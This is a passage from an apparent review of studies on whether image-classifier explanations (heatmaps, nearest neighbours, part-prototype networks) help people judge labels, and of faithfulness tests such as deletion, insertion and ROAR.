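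A stricter measure is intersection over union. The researcher keeps the part of the heatmap above some threshold, and divides the area that this region $A$ shares with the box $B$ by the area that the two cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the region covers 40 cells, the box covers 60, and they share 30, the score is 30/70 = 0.43. A third measure, weakly supervised localisation, draws a box around the region and counts a hit if that box's overlap with the human box exceeds 0.5.

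Nguyen and colleagues compared these scores with people's accuracy on the 150 correctly labelled pictures in each experiment. The correlation was highest for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, at 0.22 for overlap, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for localisation. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, it was between −0.12 and 0.07. Even at 0.22, overlap accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy between pictures. People often judged a label correctly even when the heatmap missed the object.

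Some of this weakness could be noise, because only about two people saw each picture with each heatmap. The accuracy for a single picture was therefore usually 0%, 50% or 100%, and such coarse numbers lower any correlation. The comparison also leaves out the classifier's errors, since the human box marks the true object, not the one the classifier named. The comparison gives no support for using these scores in place of a test with people, but given these limits, it doesn't prove that localisation is irrelevant to usefulness.

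Researchers still use heatmaps. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a pointing game score of 0.91 and a mean overlap of 0.72 for Grad-CAM. It also reports that three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with the heatmaps. But the radiologists had already assessed every scan once without them, so the second look may explain part of the gain.

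### Matched parts and rival classes

The same group later tried to make neighbours more useful for classes that look alike. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two classifiers that compare parts of pictures. Each finds the 50 training images most similar to the new picture, divides the picture into 49 patches and matches these with patches in each training image. It then ranks the 50 images again by each one's five best patch matches and outputs the most common label among the top 20. The user sees up to five of these images with boxes around the matched parts. The classifier uses these images to reach its answer, unlike the neighbours in the 2021 experiment.

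About 60 people tested each method on ImageNet, and about 60 others on photographs of 200 bird species. Half of the labels were wrong. These are the results for birds, with the better of the two matching methods:

| Help shown | Overall accuracy | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.50 | 41.22 |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 64.75 | 33.22 |
| Matched parts | 69.72 | 53.45 |

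Plain neighbours again made people too trusting, while matched parts helped them find errors. Much of the benefit seems to come from the boxes, because another group that saw the same images without them scored only 65.72%. People with matched parts accepted slightly fewer correct labels than people with no explanation (85.99% compared with 89.87%).

On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the people who saw no explanation did best, at 81.56%. That isn't strong evidence against explanations, because each group judged a different classifier's answers on different pictures.

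Letting people choose which parts of an image the classifier compares did not help them significantly more than fixed explanations did. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always*) let 18 machine-learning experts select the patches and watch how the classifier's answer changed. The experts scored 73.57%, against 72.68% with fixed explanations. They seem to have treated a stable answer as a sign that it was right. They caught 65.43% of errors when their selection changed the label to the correct one, but only 52.55% when the wrong label stayed the same.

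The other approach is to show images from rival classes. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed people one image from each of the classifier's five most probable classes, instead of five images from the top class. In a test with 60 people on bird images, accuracy at judging the classifier's labels rose from 54.55% to 64.58%. People rejected 49.31% of wrong labels, up from 22.28%, but accepted 79.78% of correct labels, down from 90.99%.

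Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Half the labels in the test were wrong, but the classifier labels 88.59% of these bird pictures correctly. If people behaved the same way at that rate, showing rival classes would lower their accuracy from about 83% to 76%, and accepting every label would be more accurate than either. Showing rival classes raises overall accuracy only if more than 29% of the labels are wrong. It could still be the better choice where a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection, as in some medical screening.

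Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, drew examples from the predicted class but chose typical images instead of those closest to the picture. This should make a wrong label easier to spot. They tested it on 98 English speakers with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants judged 70% of the labels correctly, compared with 65% when shown the closest images, and took 13 seconds per picture instead of 16. Their trust in the system didn't change significantly. The digits are clean and centred, so it's unclear whether typical examples would help as much with photographs of dogs.

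### Other recent studies of team accuracy

Most other explanations have also had small effects once people have the classifier's label. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart with help from a system that was right 80% of the time. People scored 73% alone, 79% with the label and 82% with a list of the features the system had detected, such as a striped chest. They scored 83% if they could also correct the list and see whether the label changed. The differences between the three kinds of help were not significant.

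About a third of the people who could correct the list never did. Without them, the group's accuracy was 86%, significantly higher than the 79% with the label alone. The people who used the feature may have been more motivated, although Bogani and colleagues found no such gain when they made the same exclusion in an experiment with fraudulent emails.

Results with doctors are similar. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7%. Individually, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 35 neurosurgeons who scored 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. Of the decisions the surgeons changed because of the heatmaps, 31% were wrong.

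A confidence score can be more useful than a heatmap. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed 139 people a picture, its true label and an explanation, and asked whether the classifier's hidden prediction was right. People were correct 69.8% of the time with confidence scores, 60.3% with Grad-CAM and between 53% and 58% with four other kinds of heatmap, where guessing would give 50%. This task differs from checking a label, because participants already knew what the picture showed and had to infer whether the classifier had identified it correctly.

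Explanations can also lower people's accuracy even when people rate them highly. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) asked people to accept or reject a computer's alignment of a flat medical image with a three-dimensional scan. Their accuracy, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in practice, was 55% without AI, 71% with the AI's verdict and 68% with the verdict and an explanation. Participants still rated the version with explanations higher for trust and helpfulness.

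## Whether examples make misread digits look right

Lay people often can't identify a dog's breed, so when they check a classifier's label they have to rely on whatever examples they see. Nearly everyone can tell a handwritten 6 from a 0, so if seeing similar zeros still raises people's opinion of the label "0" for a 6, lack of knowledge is probably not the reason.

Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, tested this in two experiments with 349 people. Their classifier was a convolutional network for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Participants saw a digit with the network's label and rated how correct the label was on a scale from 1 to 5. Some also saw the digit's three nearest neighbours, which came from a twin system and so favoured training images that resemble the digit in the features behind the predicted label. The control group rated the digits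 without these explanations. These are the average ratings for wrong labels:

| Experiment | With neighbours | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.82 | 1.62 | 0.20 |
| Second | 1.40 | 1.24 | 0.16 |

Neighbours made the mistakes look slightly more correct in both experiments. A difference of 0.20 is equivalent to one rating in five rising by a single step. All four averages are well below the midpoint of 3, so people still judged the errors to be errors. Both groups gave ratings about 0.4 lower in the second experiment, so whatever changed between the two experiments had about twice as much effect as the neighbours did.

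Neighbours made no difference to ratings of correct labels. Those ratings probably had little room to rise, since people in a later study by the same group rated correctly labelled digits 4.8 out of 5 on average.

Trust in the classifier and satisfaction with it didn't change either. The classifier's error rate had a larger effect. When more than 4% of the labels were wrong, people trusted it less and considered it less correct and less reasonable. Keane and colleagues conclude from their digit studies that examples improve people's view of a particular mistake but not their view of a classifier that makes mistakes.

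### Excuse or explanation

These results may mean that the examples make the network's mistakes seem reasonable. Suppose the network labels a 6 as a 0. The twin system then searches thousands of handwritten zeros for those most like this 6, and it will usually find some close matches. The viewer sees three zeros with the same odd shape and becomes a little more willing to accept the label. The malamutes that seemed to confirm a wrong label for an Eskimo dog had the same effect.

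The examples may instead correctly show why the mistake happened. Some people write zeros that look like sixes. The network learned from these zeros, and this 6 resembles them in the features that produced the label. If so, someone who finds the error more understandable after seeing the examples has learned something true about the network.

A participant might rate correctness as 2 instead of 1 because the label seems more likely to be right or because the mistake seems more forgivable, and the rating can't distinguish these reasons. A better test would be to ask participants which other sixes the network will misread. If they had learned from the neighbours which shapes the network confuses, they should predict its mistakes better than the control group.

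The researchers seem to have changed their view of the effect. In 2021 Keane and colleagues described the higher ratings for errors as an improvement, and Kenny's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Artificial Neural Networks With Post-Hoc Explanation-By-Example* (2022), lists making errors "seem less incorrect" among its results. But when Ford and Keane tested typical examples in 2025, they counted lower ratings for errors as success. The later standard is right for anyone who has to accept or reject labels. A developer who already knows which labels are wrong is less likely to be misled by examples that make them seem reasonable, and can use the resemblance to find out what the network confuses.

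### Unfamiliar digits

An effect of 0.2 does little harm when people are sure of the answer, but could matter more when they aren't. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, compared ordinary digits with Kannada digits, which their 96 participants were unlikely to know. The participants were native English speakers living in the USA, the UK or Ireland.

Each participant judged 21 digits in each script, in two blocks, and half started with Kannada. Before each block, they saw an average image of every digit class with its name. Each test digit appeared with its label and three nearest neighbours. Ford and Keane matched the two sets on a measure of visual similarity so that the Kannada digits wouldn't be less typical of their classes.

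| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of correct labels (1–5) | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Rating of wrong labels (1–5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Correct labels accepted | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels spotted | 77% | 43% |

People leaned slightly towards accepting wrong Kannada labels, giving them an average rating just above the midpoint. In the percentages, a rating of 4 or 5 counts as acceptance and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejection. Undecided ratings of 3 seem to be left out, because 96 people judging 12 correct labels in each script would give 1,152 ratings, but the reported totals are 1,144 for familiar digits and 1,097 for Kannada. If so, 57% of the definite answers about wrong Kannada labels were mistaken, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

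People didn't seem to notice how badly they were doing with Kannada digits. They spent 15.4 seconds on a wrong label in either script, although the Kannada errors were much harder to spot. They rated the examples for wrong Kannada labels 3.71 for helpfulness, compared with 3.49 for wrong labels on familiar digits. The highest rating, 4.77, went to examples for correct labels on familiar digits, where people hardly needed them. Ford and Keane suspect that people call an explanation helpful when the task is easy, which would be a reason to distrust helpfulness ratings in general.

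The networks were correct about 96% of the time, so Ford and Keane had to train them several times to collect enough mistakes. In the experiment, 43% of the labels were wrong, roughly ten times the networks' actual error rate. That many errors gave participants good reason to be suspicious, but they still accepted most of the wrong Kannada labels on which they gave a definite opinion. They might well be less careful in ordinary use, where errors are rare.

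Ford and Keane write that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script, but every participant saw neighbours, so the study can't show what effect they had. The difference between 77% and 43% is the effect of familiarity with the script. Neighbours may have made the Kannada errors harder to spot, as they did for dog breeds, or they may have prevented an even worse result. People shown heatmaps or prototypes for bird species also tend to believe wrong answers, so the problem is not limited to neighbours.

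### Boxes around the matching regions

With photographs, a viewer may not know which part of a neighbouring training image is supposed to match. Kenny and colleagues therefore tested their feature-highlighting method, which draws boxes around the matching regions of the test and training images. They showed 163 people 32 ImageNet photographs with the classifier's labels, 24 of which were wrong. The 8 correctly labelled photographs were included to check that people were paying attention.

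Every wrong label came with one training image. The researchers randomly split the 24 photographs into sets A and B. One group saw boxes only on set A and the other only on set B, so each photograph appeared both with and without boxes.

Kenny and colleagues first report that set B with boxes got a higher average rating than set A with boxes, 1.93 against 1.77. This is weak evidence about the effect of the boxes, because both sets had boxes and the photographs were different. They also note that set B got higher ratings in general.

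Comparing the same photographs with and without boxes is more informative. After seeing the data, the researchers separated out the errors that people had rated above 2 on average, which they considered ambiguous. There were three in set A and four in set B. In set B, boxes raised the average rating of these errors from 2.83 to 3.04. The reported p-value of 0.036 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The result justifies little more than another experiment, because the effect was found after the fact, on four photographs from only one of the two sets.

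Kenny and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the classifier had labelled "lemon". Boxes mark the flesh of the lemon in both pictures, showing the viewer that the classifier used the decoration. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge an ethical concern about making wrong labels seem less wrong, but reply that several labels can be plausible for the same photograph. This is convincing for the pot pie, because the picture does contain a lemon and the official label is arguably too narrow, but it would be a poor defence when the network labels a 6 as a 0.

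Everyone in this study saw a training image with each wrong label, so the study tests only the effect of the boxes. It doesn't show whether neighbours alone make mislabelled photographs look more correct, as they did with digits.

### Typical examples instead of close ones

If close neighbours excuse a mistake because they share its odd shape, more typical examples should expose it. Ford's doctoral thesis, *Effects of Error & Expertise on Example-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), introduced one way of adapting the neighbours for people without expertise, the Altered Neighbours Method. Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection, from 2025, picks different training images:

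1. LIME finds the most important superpixels in 1,000 training images of each class, and the method keeps those that recur in the same place.
2. It hides each of these regions across many images of the class, and discards the ones that hardly affect the network's confidence. It then groups the rest by shape and keeps up to seven masks $M^i$.
3. It makes a prototype $P_c$ of the class by taking the median value of every pixel over all its training images.
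4. It gives each training image $N$ of the predicted class a loss, and shows the three images with the lowest:

$$L(N) = \sum_i \lVert M^i \odot (N - P_c) \rVert^2$$

Suppose there is one mask, covering two pixels where the prototype has the values 1 and 0. A training image with 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one with 0.5 and 0.6 has a loss of 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61. The method ranks the first image higher, even if the digit being explained looks exactly like the second.

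The formula for choosing examples doesn't include the test digit. Unless an earlier search has narrowed down the candidates, the digit affects the choice only through its predicted label, so every digit the network labels "4" would come with the same three examples. Those examples would be prototypes of the class and couldn't show why the network misread this particular digit. The method helps people notice the error by giving up that explanation, which was the benefit of examples under the more favourable reading of the 2020 results.

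In a check on 100 digits, half of them mislabelled, the selected images were further from the test digit than ordinary neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 versus 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 versus 5.55). The second result was expected, since the method selects images close to the prototype.

Half of the 36 Kannada digits in the user study had wrong labels. Participants rated these wrong labels at 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with ordinary neighbours. The 0.34 difference is roughly twice the effect Ford, Kenny and Keane found in 2020, and this time the typical examples made errors look less correct. Ratings of correct labels barely changed, at 4.33 and 4.35. This is an advantage over showing images from rival classes, which helped people in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment catch errors but also led them to reject more correct labels.

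As correct judgements rose by five points, mistaken ones fell from 21% to 17%. The remaining answers were presumably undecided. Participants did not find the typical examples more helpful. For wrong labels, they rated typical examples 3.11 and ordinary neighbours 3.27, a difference that could be due to chance. Typical examples seem to be better than ordinary neighbours for spotting misread Kannada digits, but because both groups saw examples, the comparison does not show whether they are better than none.

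## Heatmaps and prototypes compared on bird species

Prototype networks compare small parts of a picture, such as a bird's head or wing, with stored prototypes and compute the label from those comparisons, instead of adding boxes to whole neighbours afterwards. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared two of these networks with two kinds of heatmap, in 19 studies with 50 people each. With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions about birds. Parts that the prototype networks treated as similar also often didn't look similar to people.

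### How the four methods work

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet on top of an ordinary convolutional network, whose last layer gives a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors. ProtoPNet stores 10 prototypes per label, or 2,000 for a collection of 200 bird species. Each prototype $p_j$ is the feature vector of one cell in one training image. For a new picture, the network finds the cell $z$ closest to the prototype and turns the distance into a similarity score:

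$$g_j = \max_z\ \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.69, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. The score for a label is a weighted sum of the similarities, with most of the weight on that label's own prototypes. One photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker had a similarity of 6.5 for its head and 4.4 for its wing.

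Training pulls at least one cell of every image towards a prototype of the image's class, and pushes the cells away from prototypes of other classes. The software then replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a real training image, so that it can be displayed as a picture. Adding prototypes changed accuracy on birds by −3.5 to +2.9 points, depending on the underlying network.

In *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) arranged the prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree, with one prototype at each branching point. If the closest cell is at distance $d$ from the prototype, the "present" branch gets the weight $e^{-d}$ and the "absent" branch gets the rest. A distance of 0.1 gives "present" a weight of 0.90, and a distance of 2 gives it 0.14. Every leaf contributes to the answer, but following only the most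 likely path gives the same label for 99.9% of pictures.

A typical tree for the 200 species has about 202 prototypes and needs eight decisions per picture. One path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. A tree can also expose a bias. One branching point separated grey catbirds from black terns by whether the picture showed a green leaf, because the terns in the training set usually had sky or water around them.

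The third method, BagNet, produces heatmaps. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) changed ResNet-50 so that it scores small patches separately and averages the results. Kim and colleagues used a version with patches of 33 by 33 pixels. Because BagNet averages these scores, the heatmap shows exactly how much each patch contributes to the result, but not how the network scored the patch. The heatmaps showed, for example, that BagNet recognises the tench, a large fish, partly by human fingers, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

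Only the fourth method, Grad-CAM, explains an ordinary classifier after training. The other three methods are classifiers that are interpretable by design, so the study compares forms of explanation that each use a different classifier. The classifiers' accuracy on birds was 81.0% for the ResNet-50 explained by Grad-CAM, 74.2% for BagNet, 79.9% for ProtoPNet and 81.7% for ProtoTree.

### The two tasks

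In the agreement task, participants saw a picture with the explanation for the classifier's prediction, and rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that the prediction was right. Each person judged ten pictures, five of which the classifier had got wrong. When the explanation used prototypes, participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the picture.

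In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels and had to choose the correct one. Kim and colleagues replaced the label names with numbers, because people who see a name can use what they already know and may favour whichever heatmap best marks the named object.

Showing people the names can change which method they do better with. An early version of the paper reports results on this task for everyday objects from ImageNet. Without names, people chose correctly 42.0% of the time with BagNet and 27.8% with Grad-CAM. With names, the figures were 32.0% for BagNet and 45.4% for Grad-CAM.

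### Wrong predictions that people believed

The table gives results from the agreement task on birds. In two further studies, participants saw three photographs of the predicted species next to the heatmap. The last column averages the results for right and wrong predictions. Guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | Wrong predictions believed (%) | All judgements correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 67.2 | 53 |
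| Grad-CAM with example photographs | 63.2 | 60 |
| BagNet | 57.6 | 59 |
| BagNet with example photographs | 55.6 | 64 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.6 | 60 |

People using ProtoTree were right about 54% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

People judged wrong predictions most accurately with ProtoPNet, but their overall accuracy was no higher than with Grad-CAM plus a few ordinary photographs. Some of ProtoPNet's lead over plain Grad-CAM may therefore come from simply showing training images rather than from matching parts. The photographs mostly helped people accept correct predictions. When they were added to Grad-CAM, acceptance rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, while belief in wrong predictions fell by only 4 points, which could be chance. Showing nearest neighbours had a similar effect in a task with dog breeds.

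None of the 19 studies by Kim and colleagues had a group without explanations, so they can't establish the paper's conclusion that explanations make people trust both right and wrong predictions. In the later experiment on matched parts by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, people who saw no explanation also accepted about 59% of wrong labels for birds. Much of the trust may be people's default when they can't tell the species apart, though the results do show that none of these explanations was enough to overcome it.

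### Choosing among four explanations

On pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, people chose the right label 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, where guessing would give 25%. When the classifier was wrong, people's accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%. Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree only on correct predictions.

Grad-CAM's high score is probably weak evidence that people understood the classifier. The researchers coloured the four heatmaps for each picture on a common scale, which preserved differences in strength. For ResNet-50, a Grad-CAM map is closely tied to the label's score, so the strongest map usually belongs to the label with the highest score. Someone who always picked the strongest map would do well whenever the classifier was right.

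Measurements of the heatmaps fit this explanation. The heatmaps tended to mark the bird, whichever species they were for. When the classifier was right, the map for the correct species overlapped the bird's outline more than the map for the runner-up (intersection over union of 0.38 versus 0.24). When it was wrong, the maps for the predicted species, the runner-up and the true species overlapped the outline by similar amounts (0.29, 0.26 and 0.23). People using Grad-CAM may have been using the heatmaps to gauge the classifier's confidence, which a single number would have shown more directly. ProtoPNet users had no such cue, because the researchers hid the similarity scores and shuffled the prototypes.

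ProtoTree users instead saw the path through the tree up to the last two decisions, then judged whether each of the two remaining prototypes was present. These two yes-or-no decisions lead to four possible labels. If the decisions were independent and equally hard, a score of 33.8% means people agreed with the tree on each one about 58% of the time. At that rate, someone who made eight decisions in a row would follow the tree's path about 1% of the time.

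Participants had trouble deciding whether a prototype was present. The tree structure doesn't seem to have caused this, since they correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree for fruit.

### Similar to the network, different to a person

Brendel and Bethge pointed out in 2019 that two images can have similar feature vectors in a prototype network without sharing anything a person would recognise. Nauta and colleagues also acknowledged that it wasn't always clear why their network rated a picture as similar to a prototype, and suggested indicating whether the similarity came from colour or shape.

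Kim and colleagues compared participants' similarity ratings with the networks' own scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, or practically none.

Their evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker. They ranked the prototypes by the network's similarity score and compared the ranks with people's average ratings. Since rank 1 is the most similar, perfect agreement would give a correlation of −1. The correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. Both are in the direction of agreement. Neither is statistically significant, but the comparison seems to rest on only ten points, one per rank. The results are compatible with either a large or a moderate gap between the network's similarity scores and people's ratings.

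Participants consistently applied the networks' rule of choosing the species with the most similar parts. In ProtoPNet's distinction task, they gave prototypes of the species they chose an average similarity of 2.9 out of 4, and prototypes of the other species 2.1. But they relied on their own judgments of similarity, which often led them to choose a different species than the network did.

Chen and colleagues stress that a prototype network's explanations take part in the classification, unlike those of post-hoc methods. This is true of the similarity scores, but a viewer sees two image patches and has to guess which shared property made the score high. If the network matched two wings by texture and the viewer assumes it matched them by colour, the viewer has misunderstood the classifier even though the display is accurate.

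### What participants thought of the explanations

Participants rated their understanding of each method on a five-point scale before the task, after it, and again after learning how they had done. The last rating was usually lower. In the agreement task on birds, it fell from 3.8 to 3.3 for Grad-CAM, from 4.0 to 3.7 for ProtoPNet and from 3.7 to 3.4 for ProtoTree. One participant wrote, "I thought I would do a bit better!" In normal use people don't learn their score, so they would probably keep rating their understanding higher.

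Participants also valued having an explanation. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. On average, they wanted 6.2 points more accuracy for low-risk uses, 8.2 for medium-risk ones and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. In their comments, some wanted to be able to question a prediction, while others would have switched for a gain of 1%. The question was hypothetical, though, and the explanations had just helped these participants very little.

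### Objections and a second set of tests

Colin and colleagues object that the four-way task simplifies some methods for participants. They argue that complexity is part of an explanation, so removing it makes the comparison unfair. The simplifications were large. Participants saw ProtoPNet's prototypes for at most four species instead of 200. The ProtoTree in the study had 511 nodes, and even the researchers' internal testers had found the full version overwhelming. People might well do worse with the full explanations.

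Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, have other complaints:

- Fine-grained ratings are unreliable, because people differ on what "somewhat similar" means.
- The rectangles drawn around prototypes can include parts of the bird that the network didn't match.
- Sorting prototypes by species and hiding their scores departs from how the networks reach a decision.
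- Two prototype networks and one set of birds are too few to judge the whole approach.

They therefore ran their own tests on Mechanical Turk with six prototype networks and three sets of pictures: birds, cars, and seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives. They outlined the strongly activated area instead of drawing a rectangle, and replaced the rating scales with a choice of four answers: the first item, the second, "both" or "none".

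One test asked whether a prototype marked a relevant, identifying part of its subject. Another asked whether a prototype and the matching part of a new picture showed the same thing. In the last test, people guessed the network's output from its ten most strongly activated prototypes. These are the percentages of positive or correct answers for four of the networks:

| Network | Prototype makes sense | Match looks similar | Output guessed |
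|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

TesNet is a variant of ProtoPNet that forces the prototypes of a class to differ from each other, and ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes.

The middle column is the most informative. People found most of the prototypes sensible, but even for the best network they saw a resemblance in fewer than half of the matches. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding. The new tests used neither rating scales nor rectangles, so those two objections don't apply to them.

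Davoodi and colleagues also suggest that the gap arises because a network can classify a picture correctly as long as the picture is closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, even if it isn't very close to the right one. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven animal groups with a single prototype for each, although these prototypes looked little like the parts they matched.

The first column measures plausibility, so a prototype that shows background counts as a failure even if the network relies on the background, as ProtoTree did with the catbird's leaf.

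The 96% in the last column is much less impressive than it looks, because people could answer without looking at the pictures. Each prototype came with its class number and a confidence value, so they could pick the number that appeared most often near the top of the list. The researchers had also kept only pictures for which the top ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. ProtoPool did badly because each of its prototypes came with three class numbers. It also bases each decision on many prototypes, and only 12% of its decisions stayed the same when the researchers kept just the top ten.

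### Tests of other prototype displays

Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, tested the image regions where ProtoPNet locates its evidence, but didn't show participants the prototypes. Participants watched a nearly black image gradually reveal the regions a method ranked highest, and had one minute to name the object. Across 3,836 rounds, they named it correctly 88% of the time with ProtoPNet, 84% with layer-wise relevance propagation, 75% with occlusion, and 81% with regions that other people had marked as important.

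ProtoPNet may have led only because it uncovered more of the picture, about 4,700 pixels on average compared with 3,100 to 3,300 for the two heatmap methods. The task also measures whether a person can recognise an object from the region shown, so a heatmap would fail if it correctly showed that a classifier relied on the snow behind a wolf.

Later prototype methods have not clearly closed the gap. People scored 55.0% on birds with EPIC's prototypes in 2025, close to the 58% estimated for a single ProtoTree decision. ProDG's score in 2026 was higher, but it came from an easier task.

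## Testing faithfulness by altering the image or the network

Researchers usually test whether an explanation is faithful by experimenting on the classifier, because experiments with people don't establish this. They either hide the regions that a heatmap ranks highest and check whether the classifier's score falls, or scramble the network and check whether the heatmap changes. Both tests have exposed serious faults in popular methods, but their results depend on how they are set up, and critics have found faults in the tests themselves.

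### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two widely used scores along with RISE. To compute the first, deletion, a program sets a picture's pixels to a constant colour a few at a time, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important, and records the classifier's score after each step. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the classifier's score against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better, because the classifier's score drops early when the heatmap is good.

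Suppose a picture has four patches. One heatmap's order gives the scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the patches disappear. Each step removes a quarter of the picture, so the area is

$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \tfrac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.30$$

Another heatmap's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with an area of 0.50. The first heatmap does better because it gave higher ranks to the patches that the classifier needed.

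Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels, most important first. Here a higher area is better. The two scores can disagree about the same heatmaps. Suppose two of the four patches each show one of a husky's ears, and the classifier's score is 0.9 if either ear is visible and 0.1 if neither is. A heatmap that ranks both ears first gets a deletion score of 0.40, while one that ranks one ear first and the other last gets 0.80. Both get an insertion score of 0.80, because the first ear restores the classifier's full score.

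*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp heatmaps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. It recommends deletion on the grounds that the test images stay close to the original, but this is true only of the first few steps, since deletion ends with a blank image.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues measured deletion scores of 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion. RISE also had the best insertion score. But RISE had an advantage because it builds its heatmaps from the network's scores for masked pictures, which is very close to what the test measures.

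Unlike scores based on a box drawn around the object, deletion and insertion don't penalise a heatmap for marking background that the classifier relies on. They don't measure whether the heatmap helps people.

### Masked pictures are unfamiliar to the network

A photograph with half its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training set. If the score falls, the hidden pixels may have been the network's evidence, or the network may be responding badly to an unfamiliar picture. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) also describes the opposite case, in which LIME marks the body of a bird, the researcher hides it, and the network still classifies the picture as a bird. The researcher would conclude that LIME was wrong, but the error may be in the network's classification of the altered picture.

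In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the label was therefore still in the pictures, and the first network failed largely because it had not been trained on pictures like these.

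Their alternative is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A better heatmap should lead to lower accuracy.

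Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking seemed to work, because accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they started removing the informative features, as it should.

They then tested 18 variants of heatmap methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. For comparison, they included a random ranking and an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Neither uses the network. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network) were no better than the random ranking and usually worse. SmoothGrad did no better. Two methods related to SmoothGrad far outperformed the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy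 maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

### A retrained network is a different network

The basic methods do badly in these results, but ROAR tests a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore measures whether a method finds the key features of the dataset more than whether it explains the original network.

Retraining could give a misleading result for the wolf classifier. A faithful heatmap would highlight the snow, but if a researcher removes the snow from every picture and trains a new network, that network can learn to recognise muzzles and ears instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so the faithful heatmap gets a bad score.

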